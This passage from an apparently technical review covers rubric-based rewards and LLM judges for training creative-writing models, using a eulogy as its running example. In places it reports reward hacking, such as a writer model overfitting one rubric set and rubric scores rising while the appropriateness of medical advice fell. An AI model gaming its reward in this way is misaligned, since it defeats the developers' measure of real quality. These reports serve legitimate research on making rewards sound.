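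The effect of the reward is clearest in the rows before and after reinforcement learning, because the writer model receives a rubric in both. Differences between the fine-tuning rows are harder to interpret, because a better rubric changes both which responses the model imitates and what it reads at test time.

The same problem affects the main results. The trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.871, ahead of much larger models such as Kimi-K2 at 0.859, but it received a generated rubric along with the request, while the larger models received only the request. WritingBench's criteria come from a model that read the same request, so the generated rubric probably covers some of them. These results therefore don't isolate the effect of the reward.

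Another experiment in *Writer-R1* suggests that this advantage could be large. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.796 when it answered directly. It scored 0.864, without further training, when it could revise its draft up to four times using feedback based on RubricGen-4B's rubrics. That is about the same as the trained 4B model, though the revisions also gave it more attempts. Using the extra rubric is fair because real users would get one too, but a developer may find that showing a rubric to an existing model brings much of the benefit.

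Four experts also scored anonymised responses. Their average score rose from 0.592 before training to 0.741 after for the 8B model, and from 0.546 to 0.708 for the 4B model. The improvement is therefore not just an artifact of one automatic judge. However, the experts used the benchmark's criteria and scoring rules, so their scores measure how well the texts met those criteria, not which texts they preferred.

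The gains also look less secure for literature. The benchmark's standard judge gave the 4B model 0.84 in literature and art, above the 0.79 of LongWriter-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model trained for long texts. Of three other language-model judges, two scored the 4B model below LongWriter-Zero in that domain, and one scored them about the same.

### Common faults in rubrics

A rubric can go wrong in several ways. For the eulogy, it might omit a criterion, such as truthfulness. It might count one quality several times, with separate items for "warm tone", "heartfelt mood" and "tender language". It might reward a quality it should penalise, as "uses rich and elaborate vocabulary" would for a text that people hear once. Or it might include an item too vague to distinguish one attempt from another, such as "honours her memory".

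Researchers at Meta measured the damage and proposed a repair in February 2026. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, also give a mathematical account that connects these faults. Suppose a judge compares two texts on m yes-or-no criteria of equal weight, and each criterion gives a vote for one text or the other. Let μ be how far a criterion's average vote leans towards the better text, σ² the variance of its errors, and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two criteria. The total vote then has

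mean = m·μ, and variance = m·σ² + m·(m − 1)·ρ·σ².

The judge picks the wrong text when errors outweigh the mean. If large errors are rare enough, a standard bound gives

probability of a wrong choice ≤ exp(−mean² / (2 × variance)) = exp(−(μ² / 2σ²) × m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)).

The last fraction is the effective number of criteria. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and 20 criteria count as 20. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 20 criteria count as only 20 / 6.7, or about 3. Seven such criteria count as 2.5, so adding thirteen more hardly helps. Double counting raises ρ. A vague criterion has a μ close to zero, a criterion that points in the wrong direction has a negative μ, and a missing criterion contributes no vote.

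### Repairing a rubric by splitting and filtering

The repair method is Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). A language model reads the prompt and eight sample responses and proposes a first rubric. If more than two samples satisfy a criterion, it is too broad to separate them, so the model splits it into two narrower ones. For example, "honours her memory" might become "describes something she did for someone present" and "thanks the people who cared for her".

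The software discards a new criterion if it overlaps heavily with an existing one or contradicts it. It also discards a criterion that favours responses by a weaker model (Llama 3 8B) over those by a stronger one (GPT-4o), since that suggests the criterion rewards worse responses. The software stops generating criteria after about 15 rejections, then gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree with each other. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

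Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Rubric given to GPT-4o | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written from the prompt and sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Repaired with RRD | 73.3% | 73.7% |

JudgeBench consists of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming problems, so the gain of nearly 18 points over using no rubric is weak evidence that rubrics help in judging stories. PPE is more relevant because it contains about 10,200 choices by people using chatbots. There the gain was 6.6 points, and a rubric written in one pass made the judge worse, even when the model was given sample responses.

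WritingBench and Writer-R1 both write rubrics from the prompt alone, so the poor results for such rubrics may also apply to them. But their criteria have graded levels, whereas this test used yes-or-no criteria, which can easily give two decent texts the same total.

The sample responses seem to matter as much as the repair. The method reached 73.3% on JudgeBench with samples from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 60.3% when Llama 3.1 8B replaced Gemini, which is worse than an unrepaired rubric based on good samples. For creative writing, the samples should therefore probably be strong texts that succeed in different ways.

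Training with RRD as the reward raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, from 77.9 to 82.8, compared with 79.2 for ordinary rubrics based on sample responses. Shen and colleagues also report that the reward rose by up to 160% during training, compared with 10–20% for earlier methods. That comparison is less informative because each run used its own rubrics, and a reward that starts lower can rise further.

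In one published example, the method expanded 7 criteria for the prompt "Write me an essay about monkeys" into 33. The original criteria covered things like staying on the subject and writing continuous prose. Most of the new ones are topics to mention, including seed dispersal, the illegal wildlife trade, food webs and monkeys as tricksters in folklore. An essay that covered all these topics would be exhausting to read. The overlap check also missed some repetition, since two criteria concern monkeys in visual art, music and dance.

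Another prompt asked for a sales email that was as short as possible and focused on the money the customer would make. The first rubric limited the email to 100 words and discouraged technical detail. The final version has 30 criteria, one of which rewards naming the technologies used, such as caching. It still mentions brevity, but few emails could meet most of the other 29 criteria and stay short. The method adds criteria that separate the samples, whether or not they serve the purpose. It would help to also check the rubric against the brief by making the model explain how each new criterion serves the stated reader.

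Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the check against a weaker model can fail where people prefer brevity or caution, and they recommend turning it off in such cases. For a eulogy, the stronger model may well write the more ornate text, and the check would then discard a criterion that favours plainness.

### Experts, models and preferences as sources

Experts can write precise rubrics, but they only have time to write a limited number. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark, physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations. That is a lot for expert work, but only about a quarter as many as Writer-R1 has training prompts. Experts also overlook things. A funeral celebrant writing a rubric might remember the chapel's acoustics but forget to check for invented quotations, which human writers rarely include.

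Some evidence suggests that generated rubrics can match human ones, at least for revising drafts. *Writer-R1* gave feedback based on different rubrics to three versions of DeepSeek-V3. Their revised texts scored 0.803, 0.824 and 0.838 with human-curated rubrics, and 0.803, 0.846 and 0.864 with rubrics from RubricGen-4B. For another model, LongCat-Flash-Chat, the human rubrics did best. All these scores come from WritingBench, which uses model-generated criteria and so may favour model-generated rubrics.

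A developer can also infer criteria from people's choices between responses. *OpenRubrics* shows a language model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response and has it infer criteria that explain the choice. One prompt was to rewrite "I was delighted to hear from you" in the negative. The preferred answer was "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one was "I did not hear from you". The model inferred that the answer must be in the negative and should preserve the rest of the sentence's meaning. The researchers call explicit requirements "hard rules" and more general qualities "principles".

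The same model then judges the pair again with the new rubric, and the researchers keep the rubric only if the model picks the preferred response. This filter removes many criteria that favor the worse response. A smaller model learns from the remaining rubrics to write a rubric from the prompt alone, and another learns to apply it.

Since *OpenRubrics* trains those two models separately, the first never learns whether its rubrics help the second. Rubric-ARM, the method of Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trains them in turn. The generator writes a rubric, the judge uses it to choose between two responses, and both earn a reward if the choice matches the human label. (The judge also earns some reward for addressing every criterion.)

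The judge trains first, with one fixed rubric per prompt. If it is right with probability p under that rubric, the reward for a correct choice has a variance of p(1 − p). When the generator trains, the rubric changes between attempts, so p also varies, which adds more noise. Training the judge with a fixed rubric avoids that noise and gives the generator a more stable judge to learn from. Training the generator first lowered average accuracy on a set of general benchmarks from 74.8% to 72.4%. The OpenRubrics model scored 70.1%.

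Xu and colleagues tested writing with the benchmark of subjective choices from *Beyond Correctness*. Rubric-ARM chose the preferred text 63.2% of the time, the OpenRubrics model 60.3%, and two single-score reward models 53.1% and 46.8%. Rubric-ARM did best on poetry, at 80.0%, and was below chance on scripts, at 47.8%, though some of these categories seem to be small. These numbers are hard to reconcile with *Beyond Correctness*, which reported 81.8% for generative reward models, while the best such model in Xu and colleagues' comparison reached only 59.8%.

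The gains in actual writing were modest. A 7-billion-parameter writer model trained on Rubric-ARM's choices improved from 37.4 to 39.3 on the Creative Writing Benchmark, while one trained the same way with the OpenRubrics model reached 38.8.

Rubrics learned from preferences also have the problem of mixed purposes. If the data doesn't record the purpose of each comparison, the rubric generator may learn to write criteria for the most common purpose. Training on comparisons that include the brief should prevent this, but such data is scarce.

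### What the rubric leaves out

The usual objection to all these methods is that a rubric rewards only what its author thought to write down. A eulogy might be memorable because its last line repeats something the grandmother used to say to her bees, but neither of the rubrics above would reward that. If texts without such a line score slightly higher on the listed criteria, the writer model will gradually stop producing it, even though training doesn't penalize it directly.

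Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria miss much of what crowds like in stories, which supports the objection. A direct comparison in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also supports it.

Before training, their method has GPT-5 write a weighted rubric from the prompt alone, and another model turn explicit constraints, such as a word limit, into small programs that check them. During training, a judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met. In a separate call, without the rubric, it scores the whole response out of 10. The reward is a weighted average of the rubric score, the overall score and the share of programs the response passes. The overall score counts for less as training goes on.

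The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. WritingBench scores here are out of 100.

| Reward | WritingBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.4 | 57.1 |
| Single-score reward model | 58.7 | 56.1 |
| Judge's overall score | 53.2 | 64.6 |
| Rubric | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| Rubric and overall score | 58.4 | 65.7 |
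| Rubric, overall score and programs | 59.3 | 69.2 |

On WritingBench, an ordinary single-score reward model did slightly better than the rubric and almost as well as the full combination. This weakens the case for rubrics, especially because WritingBench scores texts by written criteria and should, if anything, favour a rubric. On IFEval, the single score was the only reward that made the model worse. Rubrics seem to have a clear advantage for the explicit parts of a brief, but their advantage for prose quality is so far much less certain.

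Weng and colleagues respond by keeping the rubric and adding an overall score for the whole text. When they tested the rewards on choosing between responses, the rubric alone scored 77.0, the overall score alone 80.0 and the two together 84.7, so each apparently measured something the other missed. In training, adding the overall score to the rubric raised the WritingBench result by only 0.5, about as much as results vary between runs. Given its result in the table, a learned single score might work better with the rubric than a prompted judge does, but they didn't test that combination.

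Another reply is that people can read a rubric. If a learned score gives no weight to last lines, nobody may notice for months, whereas a developer can see that a rubric has no criterion for them and add one. The developer can also add penalties for faults that only appear during training. To find missing criteria, the developer can ask a few readers who know the brief but haven't seen the rubric to choose between pairs of texts. The best pairs to examine are those where the readers' choices differ from the rubric's scores, though some of these differences will come from a quality that nobody can put into words.

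## Scoring texts with a language-model judge given explicit criteria

A judge must apply a rubric to a text to produce a reward. Setting up a judge takes only a prompt, but whoever writes it must decide whether the judge scores one text or compares two, applies the whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time, and gives reasons before its verdict or gives none. Some of these decisions change the scores a lot, while others mostly affect the cost.

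### How much explicit criteria help

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, gave language-model judges increasingly detailed instructions and measured how well their scores correlated with human ones. With the shortest prompt, judges simply rated the quality of a response from 1 to 5. The next prompt named a criterion, such as "logicality", without defining it, and the longest added a definition and a description of each score. Across 34 criteria in eight datasets, the detailed rubric raised the correlation by at most about 4%. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation rose from 0.414 with the shortest prompt to 0.468 with the criterion's name, but only to 0.469 with the full rubric.

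The gains were larger for fiction. The average correlation with human scores rose from 0.232 to 0.318 on one dataset of short stories and from 0.193 to 0.340 on another when the longest prompt replaced the shortest. Perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a model, correlated with the human scores at 0.237 and 0.275, better than asking a judge to rate "quality" without any criteria.

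These criteria were general ones such as coherence and surprise. A language model can roughly apply a term like coherence without a long definition, but it can't infer that a text is meant for a particular funeral unless the prompt says so. Pitis and colleagues saw a far larger gain when the criterion determined which of two good responses was better. So the 4% is a fair estimate of what a longer definition adds, but a poor guide to the value of stating the purpose.

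Later studies mostly agree that what goes into the rubric matters more than how much. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found that representative examples and added context increased judges' agreement with human graders, while more complex rubrics tended to reduce it. For answers to legal questions, *SoK* (2026) concludes that a rubric written for the particular task improves agreement with human graders more than anything else. However, a legal answer contains more that a judge can check than a eulogy does.

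Rewording a rubric so that judges agree with each other may not make them agree more with human experts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges from three companies. They found the criteria on which the judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify them. For news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but agreement with human experts didn't measurably change. For medical conversations and casual chats, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the standard they had set in advance. In a rubric for eulogies, for example, changing "ends with comfort" to "the last sentence contains a word of affection" would lead every judge to give the same answer, but a eulogy could meet the new criterion without comforting the mourners.

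Some papers report much higher agreement with people. In *R2-Write* (2026), three experts were shown the judges' scores for creative writing, along with the reasoning for each, and accepted the scores about 89% of the time. But accepting a plausible score is much easier than arriving at the same score independently.

### One text or two

A judge that scores responses separately often gives them the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge used only about 20 different values and gave two responses to the same prompt identical scores 67% of the time. In GRPO, if all six eulogies in a group score 85, each has an advantage of zero, so the writer model learns nothing from them. GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs directly and recovered some of the differences lost in the scores.

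*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) uses a judge that reads the request, writes its own criteria, and then chooses between two texts. The criteria might be atmosphere and a plot twist for a scary story, or warmth and brevity for a greeting card. The judge learned from about 43,000 story comparisons and 6,000 comparisons of Chinese greetings, with the order of the two texts swapped half the time so that it couldn't rely on position.

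Wei and colleagues argue that a score such as 8 out of 10 has no fixed meaning when there is no right answer to compare it with. They also argue that absolute scores vary with the difficulty of the prompt and make it easier for a writer model to raise its reward by padding. However, they didn't test these claims by training a version that scores texts one at a time. The variation with difficulty also matters little in GRPO, which subtracts the average score for each prompt.

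During training, the judge compares each of six attempts with one other attempt picked at random:

reward = +2 if the judge picks the text, −2 if it picks the other.

This takes six comparisons per prompt, whereas comparing every pair would take 15. *SCAN* (2025) notes that the number of comparisons in full pairwise judging grows with the square of the number of candidates. Using fewer comparisons makes the reward noisy. The third-best of six texts beats three of the other five, so even a perfect judge gives it +2 in 60% of cases and −2 in the rest.

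The largest version of the judge (8 billion parameters) reached 80.7% on the story benchmark LitBench, compared with 68.8% before training and 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Wei and colleagues describe these figures as agreement with proprietary judges, although LitBench comes with human preferences, so it is unclear how well the judge matches people. Its training comparisons also came from LitBench, which gave it an advantage over Claude. A writer model of the same size, trained with the judge as part of its reward, improved from 73.7 to 80.8 on WritingBench's literature and art tasks. The reward also penalized texts of the wrong length and unnecessary planning for short texts, so the improvement can't be attributed to the judge alone.

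Pairwise comparisons can be unreliable because they can produce a winner even when two responses barely differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave pairs of responses nearly equal scores, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale. When forced to choose, the same models still picked a winner, and on many questions with tiny gaps the winner often changed between runs. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features, such as a more assertive tone, changed which response ranked higher more often in comparisons than when each response was scored separately. The judges also rarely declared a tie between responses of equal quality, even when the prompt allowed it.

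Scoring each text separately hides small differences between texts, and comparing them directly exaggerates some of those differences. For the eulogy, checkable criteria such as keeping to the family's facts suit a separate score on a scale that describes each level. It is probably easier to judge how comforting an ending is by comparing it with another.

There is also a cheap way to break ties without comparing texts. Huynh and colleagues didn't use the number the judge printed. They took the probability the model gave to each possible score and calculated

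score = sum of p(s) × s, divided by the sum of p(s).

Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, can distinguish texts that receive the same score. Suppose the judge gives two eulogies a 7. For the first, it assigned 10% to a 6, 55% to a 7 and 35% to an 8, so the weighted average is 7.25. For the second, it assigned 30%, 60% and 10% to the same scores, so the average is 6.8. The developer needs access to these probabilities, and this method probably works less well when the judge reasons before scoring, because it may then put nearly all the probability on one score.

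### Calls, reasons, models and repeats

Asking the judge about one criterion at a time keeps a well-written last line from raising the score for truthfulness. Huynh and colleagues tested this on student essays. The table gives the rank correlation between the judge's scores and those of human graders on one argumentative assignment, averaged over five criteria such as organisation and word choice.

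| Set-up | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria in one call | 0.439 | 0.520 |
| One call per criterion | 0.449 | 0.539 |
| One call per criterion, with context and three graded examples | 0.535 | 0.520 |

Separate calls helped both models slightly. The context and examples helped GPT-4o far more but cancelled Llama's gain, so developers have to test them on the judge they intend to use.

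As with trained reward models, it is unsettled whether a judge should reason before giving its verdict. Han and Kim report that, on medical conversations, a judge agreed with doctors less when a standard prompt asked for an explanation before the verdict than when it was given a plain guideline. The difference was 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the explanation may not have caused the gap. A reasonable compromise is to ask for a short quotation from the text before the score. This adds only a few words, and a program can check that the quotation appears in the text.

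The choice of judge model seems to matter more for fiction than for other prose. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had four judges apply the same rubrics to human-written passages and a model's versions of them. For sections of scientific papers, all four judges scored the human writing higher. For passages from novels, GPT-5.6 scored the human writing 4.5 points higher out of 10, but the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B scored the model's versions 0.8 points higher. A developer who tests a cheap judge only on essays could easily miss that it prefers the model's fiction.

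Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists other known biases. Judges tend to prefer longer texts, their own outputs and texts in a particular position, and they may overuse certain scores. They also struggle to evaluate answers to problems they can't solve. Their preference for their own outputs is a reason to choose a judge from a different model family than the writer model. Judges from the same family may also make the same mistakes. In Han and Kim's tests, three Claude models agreed with each other more than three small models from different companies did, although the two groups also differed in model size.

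Position bias is the easiest bias to handle. The developer can run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same text wins both times. Randomizing the order, as Wei and colleagues did in training, averages out the bias over many pairs but doesn't correct it in any single pair.

Averaging repeated scores reduces random error. If single scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of four has a standard deviation of 0.5. Murugadoss and colleagues averaged 20 scores for every judgment. How much averaging helps depends on the model and its settings. In Han and Kim's tests, repeated runs hardly ever disagreed for Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran at temperature 0 (no randomness in word choice), but disagreement reached 0.246 for GPT-6 Luna on the summaries. A judge that scores consistently at temperature 0 can still be wrong, and averaging doesn't correct a mistake it makes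 every time.

Han and Kim's 129,770 calls cost $236.69, or about 0.18 cents each. At that price, judging six attempts at each of 10,000 prompts would cost roughly as follows:

| Set-up | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each text once, whole rubric | 60,000 | $110 |
| Each text once for each of four criteria | 240,000 | $440 |
| The same, three times over | 720,000 | $1,310 |
| Each text against one other, both orders | 120,000 | $220 |
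| Every pair, both orders | 300,000 | $550 |

Real training would cost more than the table shows. Han and Kim used discounted batch services and took about 24 hours to collect the answers, and a training run can't wait that long between steps. Most of their judges' answers were only a score, and adding written reasoning would raise every cost in the table.

If money is short, it seems best to spend it first on a strong model and then on separate calls. Repeated scoring is most useful when texts have similar scores, so the developer can save it for those cases.

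### When the judge prefers the wrong text

All of this assumes that a judge that follows the criteria will favour better writing. Meta's researchers tested that assumption on scientific papers. They removed one section from a published paper, such as the introduction, and asked a model to write a replacement of about the same length, which judges then compared with the original. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges, and the judges preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. With a rubric generated for each section from GPT-5.6's instructions, the model's version scored higher every time.

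The rubrics listed the claims and results of each paper, so a section that crammed in all of them scored well, and the human author lost points for leaving things out. A eulogy rubric that listed every fact from the family would have the same fault, because it would reward a speech that recited a woman's whole life to people who already knew her.

Li and colleagues' remedy, announced in September 2026, was to tune the instructions from which a model writes rubrics. The procedure has four steps:

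1. A model reads the paper without the missing section and writes a rubric of four to six weighted criteria.
2. A judge scores the human section and the model's section on each criterion from 0 to 10, and a program combines the scores and lowers the total if the length is wrong.
3. The program calculates the gap, which is the human score minus the model's score.
4. Another model sees the gaps and the judge's brief reasons, then rewrites the instructions to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".

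The researchers ran this loop seven times on eight papers and tested it on five others. On those five, the gap rose from −4.2 to a best of +2.76. The final instructions gave the most weight to keeping to the section's purpose and counted omission as a strength.

They then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO, using the new rubrics as the reward. They did the same for continuations of novels and for Wikipedia sections. GPT-5.6 scored the results using the learned rubrics, on a scale where the human original is 10.

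| Task | Before | After | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Story continuations | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

The scores for papers are the lowest obtained across three sets of rubrics. This was a sensible precaution, because the writer model at first learned to satisfy one set more than it learned to write well. After one round of training, it scored 11.0 on that set, higher than the human authors, but its score on a second set had fallen from 10.4 to 7.0. The researchers had to train it again with both sets. For Wikipedia, they attribute the small size of the gain partly to the judge used in training.

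There were only 38 human comparisons, in which the researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. Results this lopsided are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparisons were blind only in that the texts were unlabelled, and the judges knew what the training was meant to improve. They also never compared the trained model's writing with the human originals. The results are good evidence that the training improved the writing in ways its designers wanted, but they are hardly enough to support the claim by Jason Weston, one of the researchers, that "we've solved the AI slop problem", which Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports.

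### What may carry over to fiction

The headline figures, including the 63.5% to 84.6%, are for scientific prose. The story results suggest that the problem is milder in fiction, at least for rubrics. Before any tuning, the rubrics for stories slightly favoured the human author, by 0.16 points, whereas those for papers favoured the model by 4.2. The novels were by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners, and the task was to write the next 300 words in the author's style, which is narrower than writing a story or a eulogy from a brief.

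The bias towards what is easy to list probably carries over. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three Korean undergraduates graded 24 essays by language models and six by students on a 100-point rubric. The models' essays scored 18.35 points higher on average, largely because of formal features and organisation. The students' essays scored as high or higher on creativity and natural phrasing, where the graders agreed only weakly. The sample is tiny, but people applied the rubric, so the bias came from the criteria and not from a language model's taste.

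Tuned rubrics also miss some faults. As the trained Qwen model's story score rose, its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the novels. Sentences of 27 words would be a serious fault in a eulogy, which people hear only once. A small program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths and punctuation brought the average back to about 20 without lowering the rubric score.

A developer could adapt the method by collecting eulogies that families have read aloud, having a model write competing ones from the same facts, and tuning the rubric instructions until the real eulogies score higher. The collected eulogies would have to be good. When Li and colleagues compared human papers with GPT-5.6's sections, the gap was 1.39 points for the papers a language model had judged best written and 0.37 for those it had judged worst. With mediocre eulogies, the tuned rubric might reward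 nervous jokes and other signs of a human author rather than what comforts a family.

### A judge prompt for the eulogy

The judge uses the outline below to score one text on one criterion. The developer sends the outline once for each criterion, and a program counts the words and adds up the weighted scores.

1. The situation: "A granddaughter will read this eulogy aloud on Thursday to about forty relatives and neighbours. They will hear it once. Judge how well it serves them, and not whether a magazine would print it."
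2. The rest of the brief, followed by the facts the family supplied. The prompt states that the text may use no others and needn't use them all.
3. One criterion from the eulogy rubric, such as "Ends with comfort", with the description of each level.
4. A short example of each level from eulogies for other people, so that the judge doesn't learn to look for honey.
5. What to ignore: rich vocabulary, extra length, and the absence of facts that everyone in the room already knows.
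6. The text itself, between clear markers, with a warning to disregard any instructions or self-praise inside it.
7. The answer: first the passage that decides the level, copied exactly, and then the level.

To compare two close texts, the developer can replace the levels with the question "Which ending would comfort these listeners more?", allow a tie, and run the comparison with the texts in both orders.

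Before training starts, the developer should try the prompt on a few dozen texts. These are signs that the judge is ignoring the brief:

- The ranking of texts stays the same when the magazine brief and its criteria replace those for the eulogy.
- Inserting an invented childhood anecdote doesn't lower the score for keeping to the facts.
- The literary text with the unexplained empty hive beats the plain one.
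- All four criteria rise and fall together, even for a text that is truthful but hard to follow.
- When asked for reasons, the judge praises "vivid imagery" or "a strong voice" and never mentions the listeners.
- The passage it quotes isn't in the text, or has nothing to do with the criterion.
- Adding a paragraph of general praise raises the score.
- A eulogy that would fit any grandmother gets full marks for saying who she was.

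## Combining several quality scores into one reward

A judge that applies the eulogy rubric one criterion at a time gives each text four scores, but GRPO needs one number. That number is usually a weighted average, as in the examples so far. With other rules, the same scores can produce a different winner.

### Three texts that no weighting can settle

Suppose a judge scores each of three stories about the grandmother from 0 to 1, once for how easy it is to speak aloud and once for how original it is.

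| Text | Easy to speak aloud | Original |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| R | 0.62 | 0.60 |

With two scores, a weighted average has one number to choose, the weight w on speakability:

reward = w × speakability + (1 − w) × originality.

At w = 0.8, which might suit a eulogy, P scores highest at 0.78, ahead of R at 0.62 and Q at 0.51. At w = 0.2, which might suit a magazine, Q scores highest at 0.84, ahead of R at 0.60 and P at 0.42. R never scores highest, because it beats P only if w is below 0.52 and beats Q only if w is above 0.61. Yet R looks like the best choice for a radio story, which listeners hear once and which shouldn't sound like every other story.

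One text dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. P is less original than R, and Q is harder to speak aloud than R, so neither dominates R. All three belong to the set of undominated texts, called the Pareto set.

To see why a weighted average still rejects R, imagine an editor who prints P 44% of the time and Q 56%. The average speakability is 0.62, the same as R's, and the average originality is 0.66, higher than R's. If originality has any weight, the mixture's average reward is therefore higher than R's. That average lies between the rewards of P and Q, so the better of those two texts also beats R. If originality has no weight, R ties with the mixture, but P beats both, so R loses at every weight. On a graph of the two scores, R lies in a dent below the straight line from P to Q. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning to Optimize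 Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that, in general, fixed weights can't reach undominated points in such a dent.

If these three texts formed a group in GRPO, training would discourage R. Its scores are both slightly below the group averages of 0.64 and 0.617, so its advantage is negative whatever the weights.

The remedy in that paper is to change the weights during training. In one test on mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 0.832 to 0.850 and shortened the answers, but with equal starting weights accuracy fell slightly. New weights may lead the writer model to better texts over a long run. They can't make R win within a group, though, because R loses at every weight. That takes a different rule:

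| Rule | Reward | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Sum of w_k × s_k, with the same weights for every brief | P or Q |
| Weights set by the brief | Sum of w_k(brief) × s_k | P for the eulogy, Q for the magazine |
| Learned gate | Sum of g_k(prompt) × s_k, where a network produces g_k | P or Q |
| Floor | Weighted average if every s_k reaches its floor, otherwise 0 | R, with floors of 0.5 |
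| Minimum | The smallest s_k | R |
| Judge's own weighing | J(brief, criteria, text) | Depends on the judge |

Here s_k is the text's score on criterion k, and the weights add up to 1.

### Weights that change with the prompt

The simplest way to make a combined score depend on purpose is to keep a separate list of weights for each kind of brief. *QUBRIC* (2026) keeps some criteria the same for every prompt and writes others for each prompt:

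reward = α × (weighted share of general criteria met) + β × (weighted share of the prompt's own criteria met).

For writing, the general part could cover faults that are bad under any brief.

A network can also learn the weights. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. It first predicts 19 separate ratings for a response, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network called a gate then reads the model's internal representation of the prompt and produces a number a_k for each rating. A function called softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

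g_k = e^(a_k) / (sum of e^(a_j) over all the ratings).

If the gate produced 1.4 for speakability and 0 for originality, the weights would be 0.80 and 0.20. The researchers froze the rest of the model and trained the gate with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten sets of comparisons. The gate learned whichever weights best predicted the recorded preferences, so nobody had to specify the right weights.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model it was based on. Most of the gain came from difficult chats and reasoning, and none of the benchmark's four main categories is creative writing. The gate reads only the prompt, so the developer has to put the brief there. Even then, the reward for each prompt is a weighted sum, and R still loses.

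Later mixture models need less labelling. MiCRo, for example, learns separate reward functions from pooled comparisons, so nobody has to rate responses on 19 qualities first.

### Floors, minimums and a judge's own weighing

A weighted sum lets a text make up for a serious fault with easy points elsewhere. Under the eulogy rubric, with weights of 3, 3, 2 and 2, a text that invents a childhood memory loses at most 0.3 and can still score 0.70. A truthful eulogy that earns half marks on the other three criteria scores only 0.65, though most families would surely prefer it.

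A floor of 0.5 on each score prevents this. P fails on originality and Q on speakability, so both get zero, while R keeps its weighted average of about 0.61. *CARE* (2026) uses a similar veto against reward hacking, multiplying the ordinary reward by 0 if the text breaks any special constraint and by 1 otherwise.

However, a strict floor can leave the model nothing to learn from. If all six eulogies in a group invent something, they all get zero, even if one changes only the weather and another makes up a wartime romance. Rajendhran and colleagues use a less strict reward for stories. It removes the credit for quality from severely malformed stories but keeps the penalties, so their rewards can still differ. It also multiplies a short story's reward by the square root of the ratio of its length to the requested length, with a minimum multiplier of 0.15. A story of half the requested length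 therefore keeps 71% of its reward. The researchers added this factor because very short stories gave the judge fewer sentences to criticise and so got inflated scores. A harsher length penalty often made training unstable.

A developer can also apply the all-or-nothing rule to groups of criteria. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a group earns its weight W_k only if the response meets every criterion in it:

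reward = (sum of W_k over the fully met groups) / (sum of all W_k).

The paper tested this mainly on medical advice. Training on an ordinary weighted sum raised a 4-billion-parameter model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the advice is appropriate fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Grouping the training criteria, without rewording them, brought the second score up to 34.9, still far below its level before training.

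The plain sum didn't cause the same collapse in writing. It raised the model's WritingBench score from 49.2 to 64.6, and the paper's full method raised it to 67.1. On a creative-writing benchmark, the score rose from 27.9 to 35.0 with the sum and to 37.7 with the full method. The full method also rewrites the criteria and adds conditions under which a group fails, so grouping may not explain all of its advantage over the sum. For writing, the sum seems to be a usable rule that a developer can improve on.

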